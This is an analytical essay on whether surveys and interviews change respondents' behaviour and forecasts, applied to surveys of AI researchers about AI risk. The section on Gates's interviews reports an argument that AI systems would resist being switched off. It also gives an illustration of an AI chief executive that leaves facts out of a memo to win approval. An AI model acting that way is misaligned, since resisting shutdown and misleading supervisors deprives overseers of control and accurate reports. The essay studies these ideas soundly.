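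Sherman similarly suggested that people mentally rehearse an action when they answer a question about it, and that the rehearsed version is ready for use when the occasion arises. If so, effects should be larger for actions that are easy to picture and for questions that closely match the later action. Instead, effects were smaller for actions that were easier to picture, and a close match made no difference.

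A second group of explanations holds that people may feel committed to doing what they have said they will do. If so, the effect should depend on asking people about their own future behavior, and it should be stronger when they answer a person rather than a form. The average effect was 0.22 with personal contact and 0.24 without, though only 12 of the 116 tests involved personal contact. Questions about intentions, which sound more like promises, had a smaller effect than requests for a prediction (0.12 against 0.29). That comparison is slightly biased against intention questions, because all the studies that used them took place in the field and most had long delays. Even so, these results provide little evidence that people act because they feel committed.

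Discomfort may also explain the effect. Asking people whether they will floss reminds them that they should and haven't been, and flossing relieves the discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. If dissonance drives the effect, asking should work best when people have failed to meet a clear standard, and it should stop working if they are first made to feel good about themselves. One experiment found that making people feel good about themselves did weaken the effect, but another found that people with a strong need for consistency, who should be the most susceptible, reacted no more than others.

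Wood and colleagues rated how uncomfortable a mismatch between people's answers and their behaviour would be in each study, and found no link between that discomfort and the size of the effect. The effect was also larger for shopping than for helping others (0.34 against 0.19), which would be surprising if guilt caused it. However, the effect was larger for socially approved behaviour than for disapproved behaviour, even when they analysed all the features together. For risky or undesirable behaviour, the average effect was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

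These tests of mechanism are weak. The reviewers compared different studies and scored attitudes and discomfort by guessing how each sample would have felt. With so much noise, the tests could easily miss a real mechanism. None of the explanations has been well supported or refuted.

The last explanation is that people learn something from the survey's existence. After several reminders and an offer of $50, Tomasz, the segmentation researcher, may conclude that credible people take human extinction seriously. If this explanation is right, the effect should depend on who is asking and how much effort they have made. It should also reach people who read the questions but don't answer, and appear even without questions about intentions.

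Wood and colleagues did not test this directly. They did find a larger effect in studies that paid participants (0.36) than in those that did not (0.19), as one would expect if payment signals importance. But paid studies were also more often laboratory studies with short delays, and the difference was no longer significant when they analysed all the features together. A direct test would send researchers the same questionnaire, with a famous laboratory's name on it for half of them and an unknown student's for the rest.

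### Surveys that never asked about intentions

Experiments with ordinary household surveys separate some of these explanations better than the pooled studies do. Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) ran five field experiments in poor countries for *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*. In each, they randomly chose whom to survey about health or finances, and later measured the use of a related product without relying on self-reports.

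| Country | Behaviour | Did being surveyed change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Treating drinking water | Yes, more use |
| Philippines (two experiments) | Buying health insurance | Yes, more buyers |
| Morocco | Taking a microloan | No effect found |
| India | Taking a microloan | No effect found |

In a World Bank blog post, *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*, the economist Jed Friedman reports that surveyed households in one of the Philippine experiments were 25% more likely to take out insurance, even when the offer came several months after the interview. The increase is relative, so if 8 in 100 unsurveyed households had bought a policy (an invented figure), 10 in 100 surveyed households would have.

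None of the surveys asked people what they intended or expected to do, so the result can't be explained by people keeping a promise or having rehearsed the action. They are also unlikely to have bought insurance to please the interviewer, who never returned, and the purchase data came from administrative records. At most six questions out of hundreds dealt with insurance, so households couldn't easily have guessed that it was the point. The small number of questions also makes it less likely that they bought insurance because the survey made it look important.

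Zwane and colleagues favour limited attention as the explanation. People can only think about so many things, and a survey makes them think about a neglected one for a few minutes. Poor households may already be thinking about borrowing money, so a reminder would have no effect, but they may not be thinking about insurance. This explanation is reasonable, but it was proposed after the results were known. A proper test would measure how often people think about a topic before the survey, then check whether the survey affects those who rarely think about it.

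The Kenyan experiment also suggests that repetition matters. Families interviewed every two weeks were much more likely to be chlorinating their water than those interviewed every six months, even though chlorination was only part of the questionnaire. The reviews of health trials, by contrast, found that more intensive questioning had no greater effect than less. But few of those trials tested anything like a visit every two weeks, which is harder to forget than a longer questionnaire.

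The frequent questions about diarrhoea also distorted the researchers' estimate of the health benefits of cleaner springs and wells, because being asked them changed how families treated their water.

### Interviews about a danger

All these studies measured actions, not whether asking about a danger makes it seem more important. The second effect is closer to what critics of ESPAI fear.

Bridge, Reeder and colleagues (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 1977) tested whether interviewing people about a danger changes how important they think it is. Their title, *Interviewing Changes Attitudes—Sometimes*, suggests a mixed result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any serious interview makes its subject seem serious. Limited attention fits better, since an interview can do little to draw attention to a danger people already have in mind, but other explanations would fit as well.

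A study from the 1970s of other dangers gives some precedent for the charge that a survey about extinction spreads worry about extinction, but it cannot show whether this interview effect exists among AI researchers. An investigator could test that by randomly assigning researchers to be surveyed or not, then asking both groups ESPAI's question about the priority of AI safety research. A difference between the groups' answers would show that the effect exists in this population.

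### Looking things up

After the survey, the most likely thing for Tomasz to do is read something, but very few experiments have tested whether being surveyed leads people to do this. None of the 41 studies reviewed by Rodrigues and colleagues measured whether people looked for information. The outcomes they measured included drinking, exercise, sexual behaviour, blood donation, screening, snacks, flossing, vaccination and hand-washing.

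The closest match is a question in the studies pooled by Wood and colleagues, which asked people whether they would exercise, watch the news or read books in the next six days. Wood and colleagues grouped reading with other behaviour that fitted no category, and the eight tests in that group averaged an effect of 0.30, with a wide interval from 0.09 to 0.51. This mildly supports the idea that a survey can make people read more. But predicting that you will read a book is quite different from failing to answer a question about AI and then wanting to know the answer.

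The standard explanations don't include this kind of curiosity. They mostly involve people acting on attitudes, standards or intentions they already have. If curiosity is the cause, the people who look things up should be those who noticed that they had no idea, rather than those with the strongest views. A respondent who types 5% for extinction after ten seconds might look into the question later, or might just go back to work.

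AI Impacts could cheaply test whether being surveyed raises later interest by emailing every respondent a list of readings on AI forecasting and risk. A random half would get the email just before the survey opens, and the other half just after they finish it. If the second group opened more of the readings, the questions would probably have made them curious, although people are also more likely to open an email from someone they have just dealt with. Adding a second list on an unrelated subject to both emails would help separate these two explanations.

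### How far this applies to AI researchers

The largest of these reviews, by Wood and colleagues, excluded studies that asked about anything other than respondents' own future behaviour. It would have excluded ESPAI, which asks what machines will do. ESPAI respondents therefore have almost nothing to promise or mentally rehearse. If the survey asked Tomasz whether he plans to read a safety paper this month, the case for expecting an effect would be much stronger.

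Discomfort is only a slightly more plausible explanation. A researcher who has just put the chance of extinction at 10% might feel that he ought to act. But he may see preventing extinction as somebody else's job, unlike flossing, which is plainly his own. The remaining explanations, attention and signalling, could both apply to a survey that never mentions the respondent's plans. The household surveys are the best precedent, although interviewers conducted them face to face and asked about the family's own health and money.

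ESPAI respondents also have less opportunity to act. In most of the experiments with real outcomes, people were given a specific opportunity, such as an election, an insurance offer or an appointment for a test. Nothing like this follows ESPAI, and the nearest equivalent is a safety paper that would have appeared in Tomasz's feed anyway. Opening that paper takes one click, while changing research field is one of the hardest professional decisions. This matters because Wood and colleagues found a medium-sized effect for the easiest actions and a small one for everything harder.

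The effect also depends on who the respondents are. It averaged 0.31 among students and 0.12 among other adults, and sample type was one of the few features that still mattered in the combined analysis. Doctoral students who publish at machine-learning conferences may fall somewhere in between. It is unclear whether newcomers to a subject react more than experienced people do. One study of computer purchases found a stronger effect among people who had never owned a computer, while work on blood donation found a stronger effect among experienced donors. If limited attention is the right explanation, the effect should be largest among researchers who say they have hardly thought about AI's social impacts, and it should shrink as the subject becomes harder to avoid.

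Some respondents may react against the survey. Studies that asked people how much they would regret not acting had a smaller effect than studies that didn't (0.08 compared with 0.26), possibly because participants felt someone was trying to manipulate them. Dietterich had a similar suspicion about ESPAI's questions on extinction. If many researchers share it, asking could put as many people off the subject as it draws in.

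LEAP surveys its panellists monthly, which is closer to the fortnightly visits the Kenyan families received. Panellists have little time to forget the subject between rounds, so any effect on what they read should last as long as the surveys continue.

The most reasonable guess is that a single survey of about 16 minutes has a very small effect on easy actions, such as opening a paper, and almost none on difficult ones. For example, the survey might raise the share of respondents who read something about AI risk in the following month from 10% to 11%, in line with the pooled estimate for health. To detect that difference reliably, a trial would need nearly 15,000 researchers in each group, more than five times as many as have answered any edition of ESPAI. Detecting an effect as large as Wood and colleagues' uncorrected average would take only about 800 in each group, so a trial could at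 least rule out an effect of that size.

A one-point average effect could come from one respondent in a hundred reading a paper they would otherwise have skipped, while the other 99 carry on as before, rather than from everyone changing a little. Among the 2,778 respondents of 2023, that would be about 28 people. Learning what their reading led to would require asking researchers individually, because an average doesn't show it.

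## What AI researchers reported after interviews and arguments about AI risk

In 2022 Vael Gates, who hopes to get more AI researchers working on safety, interviewed 97 of them and asked most of them months later whether the conversation had changed anything. This study comes closest to showing how a survey affects AI researchers, but it relies on self-reports and had no control group. Two later studies recorded people's views before and after they heard or read arguments about AI risk. One was a small randomised experiment with AI experts, and the other was a poll at a public lecture. Most people in these studies were given arguments as well as questions, so the results are more useful as a rough upper limit on a questionnaire's effect than as an estimate of it.

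### An hour with an interviewer

According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, 92 of the interviewees came from a random selection of submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five came through recommendations. Their median age was about 30, and 38 of them were doctoral students. Researchers had to agree to an interview lasting most of an hour, so even with random selection, the sample probably leans towards people who like talking about the future of AI.

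The interviews described in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) lasted 40 to 60 minutes and centered on arguments for concern about advanced AI. Gates began by asking researchers about their own field, their hopes and worries about AI, and how they pictured the world in 50 years or more. The next question was when, if ever, AI would be able to replace all current human jobs. Before asking it, Gates described the progress from the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 to the language model GPT-3, and suggested that more money, more talent and better hardware might continue the trend to that point.

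Gates then presented two arguments for AI risk and asked whether they seemed valid. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, which is known as the alignment problem. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off, because a system that is off can't reach its goal. Gates illustrated the second with an AI chief executive that leaves awkward facts out of a memo so that its human supervisors approve its plan. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers accepted the first argument, and 55 accepted the second.

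Some researchers had no settled view on whether AI would ever be able to do every job. Nine each said, within one conversation, both that it would and that it never would. About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates also asked some of them whether the interview had changed their mind about anything, and 24 of the 58 with a recorded answer (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If the other 39 had all said no, the share among all 97 would have been 25%.

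### Five months later

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed three yes-or-no questions to 86 of the researchers. Gates asked for permission to publish their anonymised transcripts, which the other 11 had already given, and asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

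With 82 people, the true shares could be anywhere from 40% to 62% for beliefs and from 9% to 24% for actions because of random error alone. Non-response bias is a smaller problem here than in any large survey of the field. If the 15 people without an answer had all said no, the shares would still be 43% and 12%.

The email asked only for a yes or a no, so nobody knows which beliefs changed or what the new actions were. Interviewees could truthfully have said yes because they now thought extinction was more likely, found the arguments worse than they had expected, or thought about the subject more often. A new action could be anything from reading a paper to starting a project.

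The only clues come from comparing people's July answers with what they said in the interview. The "accepted" rows below are published figures. The "did not" rows are the totals for all 82 minus those figures, so they include a few people who gave no answer about the argument.

| In the interview | People | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alignment argument | 47 | 45% | 19% |
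| Did not | 35 | 60% | 9% |
| Accepted the switch-off argument | 46 | 54% | 11% |
| Did not | 36 | 47% | 19% |

Researchers who accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect less often than those who didn't, which suggests that "lasting effect" didn't mostly mean becoming more worried. Perhaps the unconvinced found the conversation interesting, were persuaded later, or left with firmer objections. The patterns for the two arguments are also opposite for both outcomes, and chance could easily produce all of these differences. Gates concludes that neither a researcher's timelines nor their sympathy for the arguments predicts whether the interview will affect them.

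Reporting a change of mind during the interview did predict reporting a lasting effect. The correlation between the two answers was 0.49 among the 50 people who gave both, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Gates and a colleague tested many pairs of variables without correcting for it, but this result (p = 0.0004) would remain significant after a correction for a hundred tests. It suggests that the answers reflect something stable about how people experienced the interview. That could be a real change in belief or a tendency to give an interviewer encouraging answers, since both reports went to the same person. Seven of the 19 people who had said that they hadn't changed their minds also reported a lasting effect five months later, so "lasting effect" evidently covers more than a change of mind.

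### The twelve who did something new

None of the 12 researchers who reported a new action had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. This is less strange than Gates finds it, given which researchers answered which questions.

Of the 12 people who reported a new action, five have no usable answer to the question about working on alignment. Gates asked it of only some interviewees, and less often of those who rejected the arguments. The other seven fell into the "no" category. Eleven people who had expressed interest also replied in July, and none reported a new action. This pattern may well be luck, because if interest made no difference, all seven actions would fall among the uninterested by chance about 8% of the time.

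It may also come from the way the answers were sorted. The "no" category included people who had said yes because they took the question to be about safety in general and already worked on near-term safety topics, such as robustness or fairness. They can act within a week, for example by adding a robustness test to an experiment. The interested researchers faced a bigger step, since almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Gates thinks many researchers heard the question as asking whether they had room for an alignment project close to their current work. If so, "interested" describes a distant possibility, and it isn't surprising that nothing had come of it by July.

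This question resembles those in experiments on the question-behaviour effect, because it asks people about their own future conduct. If saying "I might" committed people to acting, those who expressed interest should have acted most. In the July data, seven of the 41 people who had answered the question reported a new action, compared with five of the 41 who had not. That difference is only two people, and Gates did not choose at random whom to ask, so it is not evidence of an effect.

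Almost all of the 12 had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. People who already knew the term went through much the same interview and rarely did anything new afterwards. The correlation is weak (−0.24, with p = 0.03 before any correction), but it is consistent with two explanations. Hearing an argument for the first time may have mattered, or the interview may have drawn attention to a neglected subject, one that people who knew the term had presumably already given some attention.

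### How much of this the interview caused

The question in the July email was very hard to answer correctly, because researchers had to know what they would have believed if Gates had never contacted them. That belief is the unobservable Y(0) of the first section.

He also had other reasons to think about AI that spring. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. In June, AI Impacts began sending its 2022 survey to half of the people who had published at the same two conferences the year before. Some of Gates's interviewees had probably received that survey's questions about AI risk before they were asked about their interviews.

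The July questions were about whether the interview had changed the researchers' beliefs, so people who had not been interviewed could not have answered them. A comparison would have needed a question that both groups could answer, such as when AI will be able to do every job. Gates did not repeat that question in July. Repeating it would have shown which way the interviewees' forecasts had moved, but not why.

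The 2022 ESPAI could in principle have supplied the missing comparison, since interviewed and uninterviewed authors received the same questions. But if half of the 92 randomly selected researchers were on its mailing list and 17% of those took part, only about eight of them are in its data, which is too few to reveal any plausible effect.

Some researchers may have said yes out of politeness, since they were replying to the person who had spent an hour with them and who fairly obviously hoped the conversation had mattered. Still, half said no to the question about beliefs and 85% said no to the one about actions, so many clearly felt free to give a disappointing answer. At least a few of the 12 who said yes about actions probably did something they would not otherwise have done.

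A questionnaire may not have the same effect. The interview lasted about three times as long as ESPAI, which takes 16 minutes, and the interviewer presented arguments and answered objections. ESPAI also shows some respondents a short argument, so the two differ more in strength than in kind. If the interview led about one researcher in seven to report some new action, ESPAI should lead far fewer to do anything.

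### Five minutes of reading

The Gates interviews also supplied the material for an experiment with a control group. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used the language model Claude to extract interviewees' objections to AI safety from 42 of the transcripts, and turned the most common ones into nine statements. These included the claims that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated and that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors. Of the 111 who answered, two-thirds were academics and about one in ten worked on AI safety.

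The participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Software then gave each of them one of four passages at random, which took less than five minutes to read:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about several technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of AI in the near future
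- a WIRED article about a technique for blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the control

Afterwards they rated the same nine statements again.

Members of the control group answered questions about catastrophic risk twice and read no argument about it in between, so any change in their answers is the closest available measurement of how asking alone affects AI experts. Field shows this change only in a chart, which covers three of the statements and gives no figures for it. Field describes the changes in opinion as minor. Participants as a whole became slightly more concerned, but Field found no significant effect of the readings, and people responded much the same way to Aschenbrenner's scenario as to the WIRED article.

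So there is no sign that being asked changed anyone's views, but the experiment could easily have missed a change. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per group if the software divided them evenly. Answers to the statement that risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19. Assuming that people's first and second answers correlate at 0.75, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the control group's average only if it was at least about half a point. Academics and safety researchers differ by 1.7 points on this statement, so being asked could have closed a quarter of that gap without the experiment reliably detecting it.

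The control group also doesn't isolate the effect of being asked, because reading an article about malicious uses may itself raise concern about AI. People gave their second ratings minutes after the first, when they could still remember their answers and might have wanted to look consistent. The experiment ended the same day, so it couldn't detect whether the questions made anyone curious enough to read about the subject the following week.

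Field takes the small shifts as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews and may react defensively to arguments. Some of the written comments support this. One participant complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, and another said the passage contained drama but no evidence. But Field also suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, because participants who were more familiar with the idea that AI systems will tend to seek self-preservation were less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, a good introduction should reduce it, but the Russell excerpt, which readers found the most convincing of the four, had no detectable effect. Five minutes may be too short to change people's views, or the groups may have been too small to detect a change. The correlation would also arise if people who already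 worry about AI go on to read the safety literature, in which case teaching sceptics the terminology would change little.

### An hour with an advocate

The best figures on how much sustained argument can shift people's views come from the Harvard event whose audience gave such high estimates of extinction risk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, so Soares was helping to measure his own persuasiveness.

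*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 of about 180 attendees, who answered the same questions before and after the event. Half of them worked outside academia, and only eight were faculty or academic researchers. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which overstates the change. Of the 89, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

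People who said they had known little about the arguments moved the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

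This fits the finding that most of the interviewees who took new actions had never heard of alignment. But the organisers asked about earlier exposure only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might have decided they had known little before. That alone could produce part of the pattern. The ten experts rated their exposure to arguments about AI risk, not their knowledge of machine learning, so many AI researchers would belong in one of the first two rows. Their technical knowledge might make them harder to persuade, though, as Field's results perhaps suggest.

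The study had no comparison group, and the second poll came straight after the talk, when agreeing with the speaker was easiest. Nobody knows how much of the six-point rise remained a week later. The first poll may also have contributed to the rise by making people commit to a number and then listen for reasons to change it. The main analysis excludes 24 people who heard the talk but answered only the second poll. Comparing them with the other 89 would be a crude check on the first poll's effect, but some of them may have arrived late, and a group of 24 could reveal only a very large difference.

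AI researchers' median answer is 5%, so a six-point rise from about 50% doesn't apply directly to them, but comparing odds gives a rough equivalent. Going from 50.5% to 56.9% raises the odds of catastrophe by about 30%, and the same proportional increase would take a researcher from 5% to 6.4%. The 12-point rise among people who had heard only a little would take the researcher to about 8%. These effects were measured within minutes of the end of an hour of argument. A 16-minute questionnaire would presumably have a smaller effect, and a respondent who rounds to the nearest five would probably answer 5% again.

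## What repeated questioning does to forecasts

Gates interviewed each researcher once. Central banks ask the same households the same question every month, so they can track how the answers change. Their surveys provide the best measurements of panel conditioning in forecasts, although the respondents are ordinary people forecasting prices. The banks don't randomise who gets asked, so the evidence comes from comparing people who have answered different numbers of times.

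### Between the first answer and the second

Suppose a survey asks Ines, a panellist, how much prices will rise over the next year. She has never thought about it, remembers that coffee has become expensive, and says 10%. Having to answer makes her realise she doesn't know. In the following weeks she notices a headline about 2% inflation, or she looks the figure up because she expects the survey to ask again. In the second round she says 4%.

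Her answer could also have fallen without her learning anything about prices. Perhaps she believed all along that they would rise by about 4%, and needed one round to get used to expressing that as a number. Or she may have discovered that some answers lead to more questions. *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* (Toepoel, Das and van Soest, 2009) describes an American health survey in which people reported fewer difficulties with daily life the second time, apparently because each one they reported the first time had led to a series of follow-up questions. She might instead remember saying 10% and repeat it to look consistent.

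These routes predict different things about the forecasts.

| Between rounds, panellists | Average forecast | Spread between people | Stated uncertainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learn about the subject | Moves towards the published facts | Narrows | Usually falls | Usually improves |
| get better at expressing a view they already had | Moves if their early errors leaned one way | Narrows | Falls | Improves somewhat |
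| take shortcuts | Moves towards the easiest answer | Narrows | Appears to fall | Gets worse or stays the same |
| repeat their old answer | Stays put when news should move it | Stays the same | Stays the same | Gets worse as things change |

A fall in uncertainty is consistent with most of these routes, so it does little to distinguish between them. The accuracy of the forecasts and the direction in which they changed are more informative.

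### Twelve months in the New York panel

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run its Survey of Consumer Expectations online every month since 2013. About 1,300 people take part each month, including roughly 150 new ones, and each can stay for up to 12 months. Kim and Binder (2023) used the survey's data in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations* to measure how forecasts change with *tenure*, the number of rounds a person has answered, including the current one.

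News also changes people's forecasts from month to month, which makes the effect of repeated questioning harder to isolate. But in any given month, some people are answering for the first time and others for the fifth or twelfth, and all of them have been exposed to the same news. As an invented example, suppose newcomers forecast 7% on average in March. In April, a new group of newcomers forecasts 6%, and the March group forecasts 4%. The March group's forecast has fallen by three points. News accounts for one point, because the newcomers' forecast also fell by one point, and having answered before accounts for the other two.

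Kim and Binder do this for all months at once with the equation

forecast = βₛ + αᵢ + γₜ + error

Here αᵢ is person i's usual forecast level, γₜ is whatever raises or lowers everyone's forecasts in period t, and βₛ is the average difference between a person's answers in round s and round one. They kept only people who completed all 12 rounds, so attrition could not change the average. Including people who left early or skipped a round gave similar results.

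The method's one weakness is that it can't distinguish a steady effect of tenure from a steady drift in everybody's expectations, because each extra month of tenure is also a month later on the calendar. Kim and Binder mostly deal with this by estimating γ for each quarter instead of each month, which makes the equation solvable but would still count a perfectly steady drift as an effect of tenure. Drift can hardly explain what they found, though. It would have had to lower expectations by about 20 percentage points over the seven years of data, and newcomers were still forecasting 11.5% on average in March 2020.

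People lowered their forecast for the coming year's inflation by 1.2 percentage points immediately after the first interview. Their forecast was about 2.2 points lower after six months and 2.6 points lower by the twelfth round. Kim and Binder report that most of the decline came in the first two months.

The survey also asks people to divide 100% among ranges of possible inflation. Uncertainty, measured as the width of the middle half of that distribution, was 34% smaller in the twelfth round than in the first. Forecasts also became more accurate. Compared with the first round, the average miss was 2.0 points smaller in the second and 4.3 points smaller in the twelfth.

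The effect was much smaller, about half a point, when Kim and Binder took the average forecast from the ranges instead of the single number people typed. They think the ranges themselves are the reason. The outermost ranges begin at 12% inflation and 12% deflation, and those near zero are narrow, so a newcomer can guess from the layout that inflation is normally a small number. Almost a third of newcomers had just typed a figure beyond those limits. They had therefore learned something from the form before the first round was over, much as the public seems to have learned from the "1 in X" format that extinction belongs among very rare events.

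### Whether people learn or just get used to the question

Kim and Binder think the survey makes people pay attention to inflation. Inflation forecasts fell by 2.2 points right after the first interview in the quarter of people who were most uncertain at first, but changed only slightly in the least uncertain quarter. Forecasts also changed less among richer, better educated and retired people, and among the 52% who correctly answered a question about what inflation does to savings. People's forecasts of their own earnings changed much less than their inflation forecasts, presumably because most people already pay attention to their earnings.

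They also counted the New York Times articles each month that contained the word "inflation". The count correlated at 0.55 with the forecasts of repeat participants and 0.38 with those of newcomers, which could mean that people notice such articles more after a survey has asked them about inflation. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each month has several times as many repeat participants as newcomers. This makes the repeat participants' average forecast less noisy, which alone would raise the correlation.

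A referee suggested instead that people's beliefs stay the same and they get better at reporting them. Suppose everyone expects 3%, but newcomers overshoot by an amount that is usually small and occasionally huge. As they get used to the question, the huge errors disappear and the average falls, although nobody has changed their mind. Kim and Binder illustrate this with a lognormal error, whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². The average error is exp(σ²/2), so if practice reduced σ from 1.5 to 1 (invented values), the average overshoot would shrink from 3.1 points to 1.6.

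The best evidence that practice at filling in the form isn't the full explanation comes from an older survey. The University of Michigan's consumer survey interviews people at most twice, six months apart, and its data go back to the late 1970s. Repeat participants gave inflation forecasts 0.3 percentage points lower than newcomers on average, but the gap varied with economic conditions. Their forecasts were 0.8 points lower in 1982, when inflation was falling fast, but almost 0.4 points higher in 2021, when inflation was rising. Practice wouldn't make people lower their forecasts in one decade and raise them in another, but learning about inflation would. Kim and Binder concede that reporting errors might also vary with economic conditions, and that both practice and learning may play a part.

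There is little direct evidence that panellists look things up. Toepoel and colleagues review two studies from 2001. One found that new panel members followed the news slightly more in their first month and then went back to their old habits, and the other found no difference.

### The same question in the euro area

The European Central Bank copied much of the New York design for a survey that began in April 2020 and now covers 11 countries. People can stay for 24 rounds, twice as long as in New York. In *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area*, Gautier and Montornès (2025) analysed more than 950,000 answers from about 105,000 people. They found that inflation forecasts for the coming year fell by about half a percentage point after the first round and about 1.5 points by the sixth. After a year, forecasts settled between 2 and 2.5 points below the starting level and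 stayed there until people left the panel.

The difference from New York's 2.6 points is small and could easily come from choices of method. Kim and Binder compared each person's answers with their own first answer. Gautier and Montornès mainly compared different people answering in the same country and month, adjusting for characteristics such as age and income. They found that the choice between these comparisons mattered little, but the handling of extreme answers mattered a lot. Discarding extreme answers instead of capping them cut the effect by half a point, and a statistical method that gives them less weight reduced it to about one point. Much of the average effect therefore comes from a minority of people whose first answer is very high.

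Their breakdown by first answer points the same way. People whose first forecast was above 10%, about 15% of the total, lowered their forecasts a lot, while those who began at 4% or less raised theirs. Some of this would happen even if nobody learned anything, because a person who gives an extreme answer once usually gives a more ordinary one the next time. Their comparison of attentive and inattentive households has the same problem. They called a household attentive if its first estimate of current inflation was within two points of the official figure. Attentive households showed almost no effect, while inattentive ones lowered their forecasts by about three points within six months. But someone who typed 25% by mistake in round one would count as inattentive and then appear to learn.

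Learning should make forecasts more accurate, so Gautier and Montornès used the change in accuracy to estimate how much of the fall in expectations learning explains. The average error shrank by only about one point over 24 rounds, so they attribute about half of the fall to learning. They suspect that much of the rest comes from survey fatigue. The share of people forecasting exactly zero inflation rose by about ten percentage points over the same number of rounds, and people who say that prices will stay "exactly the same" can skip the question that asks for a number.

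The growth in zeros is good evidence of shortcuts. The one-half figure is less certain because euro-area inflation jumped in 2022. A panellist who had looked up the low official rate in early 2021 and lowered his forecast to match it therefore ended up further from the truth. Over a period of steadier inflation, the same amount of learning might have explained more of the fall.

The survey also changed people's views of the wider economy. After 12 rounds, their forecast of the unemployment rate was about three percentage points lower, and their growth forecasts gradually rose by about one percentage point. Both changes made the forecasts more accurate, because people tend to start out too pessimistic. Forecasts of their own income did not change detectably.

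Once the mix of new and experienced panellists is stable, tenure lowers the published average by a fairly constant amount, so the average still shows the trend. The average was hardest to interpret in the first year, because everyone had joined at the same time. As they gained experience, the average fell for a reason unrelated to the economy. LEAP also began with a single large intake.

### Questions that have an answer to look up

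Most survey questions show much less conditioning than inflation forecasts do. Kim and Binder report that an earlier study of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, found significant conditioning in about 12% of the questions it tested, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

Toepoel and colleagues tested which kinds of question repeated surveying affects. In June 2007 they put nine yes-or-no questions about food infections and pensions to two Dutch panels. One had 981 respondents, who filled in questionnaires every week and had belonged to the panel for more than six years on average. They had answered questions on both topics before. The other panel had 2,809 people taking their first survey. The table leaves out one of the nine questions, which asked whether people had retired.

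| Question | Experienced panel, yes | New panel, yes |
|---|---|---|
| Do you know what campylobacter is? | 25.2% | 13.9% |
| Do you know what cross-infection is? | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Do you know what salmonella is? | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Have you heard of a certain pensions foundation? | 39.7% | 22.0% |
| Did you think about your retirement age last year? | 60.5% | 59.1% |
| Will pensions be higher in about ten years? | 24.1% | 26.8% |
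| Will people be more satisfied with their pensions then? | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| Will many people retire partially in the future? | 64.0% | 62.8% |

Only the questions about campylobacter, cross-infection and the foundation showed significant differences. These depended on how often a person had answered that exact question. Once the analysis took this into account, belonging to the experienced panel made no further difference. However, respondents only had to say that they knew the term, and some may have recognised it from the previous questionnaire without knowing what it meant.

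The last three questions are the most relevant here because they are forecasts, although Toepoel and colleagues classify them as attitudes. Years of surveys had no detectable effect on the answers, but a shift of three or four points could have gone undetected. *Can I Use a Panel*, an earlier study by the same team (Das, Toepoel and van Soest, 2007), also found conditioning in knowledge questions but not in expectations about the future. *Panel conditioning in difficult attitudinal questions* (Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel) found that newcomers say "don't know" more often, but that the preferences people express hardly depend on their experience with surveys.

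Inflation forecasts likely change when pension forecasts don't partly because they depend more on knowledge. Someone who learns that prices rose by 2% last year has most of what they need to make a sensible forecast for next year, but no published figure shows whether people will be satisfied with their pensions in ten years. The answer format probably matters too. Ines can go from 10% to 4% when she has to type a number, but she would have said yes both times if the survey had asked whether prices would rise.

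### People who forecast for months

Taking part in a forecasting tournament is far more work than answering a monthly questionnaire. Participants estimate the probability of specific events, revise their estimates as news comes in, and receive scores for accuracy. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes (2019) tested whether taking part changes people's politics. They recruited people for a tournament and randomly assigned some to a control group that made no forecasts (Harford 2018, *Why good forecasters become better people*). One tournament question was whether President Trump would announce within his first 100 days that the US would leave the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. The study is one of the few experiments in which forecasting was the treatment.

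By the end of the tournament, the forecasters held more moderate views on policy than the control group and thought the other side was less extreme. The tournament lasted two years, according to Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters. Neither account includes the size of the difference. Attrition might explain some of it, if committed partisans were more likely to quit the tournament than to quit the control group, whose duties were much lighter.

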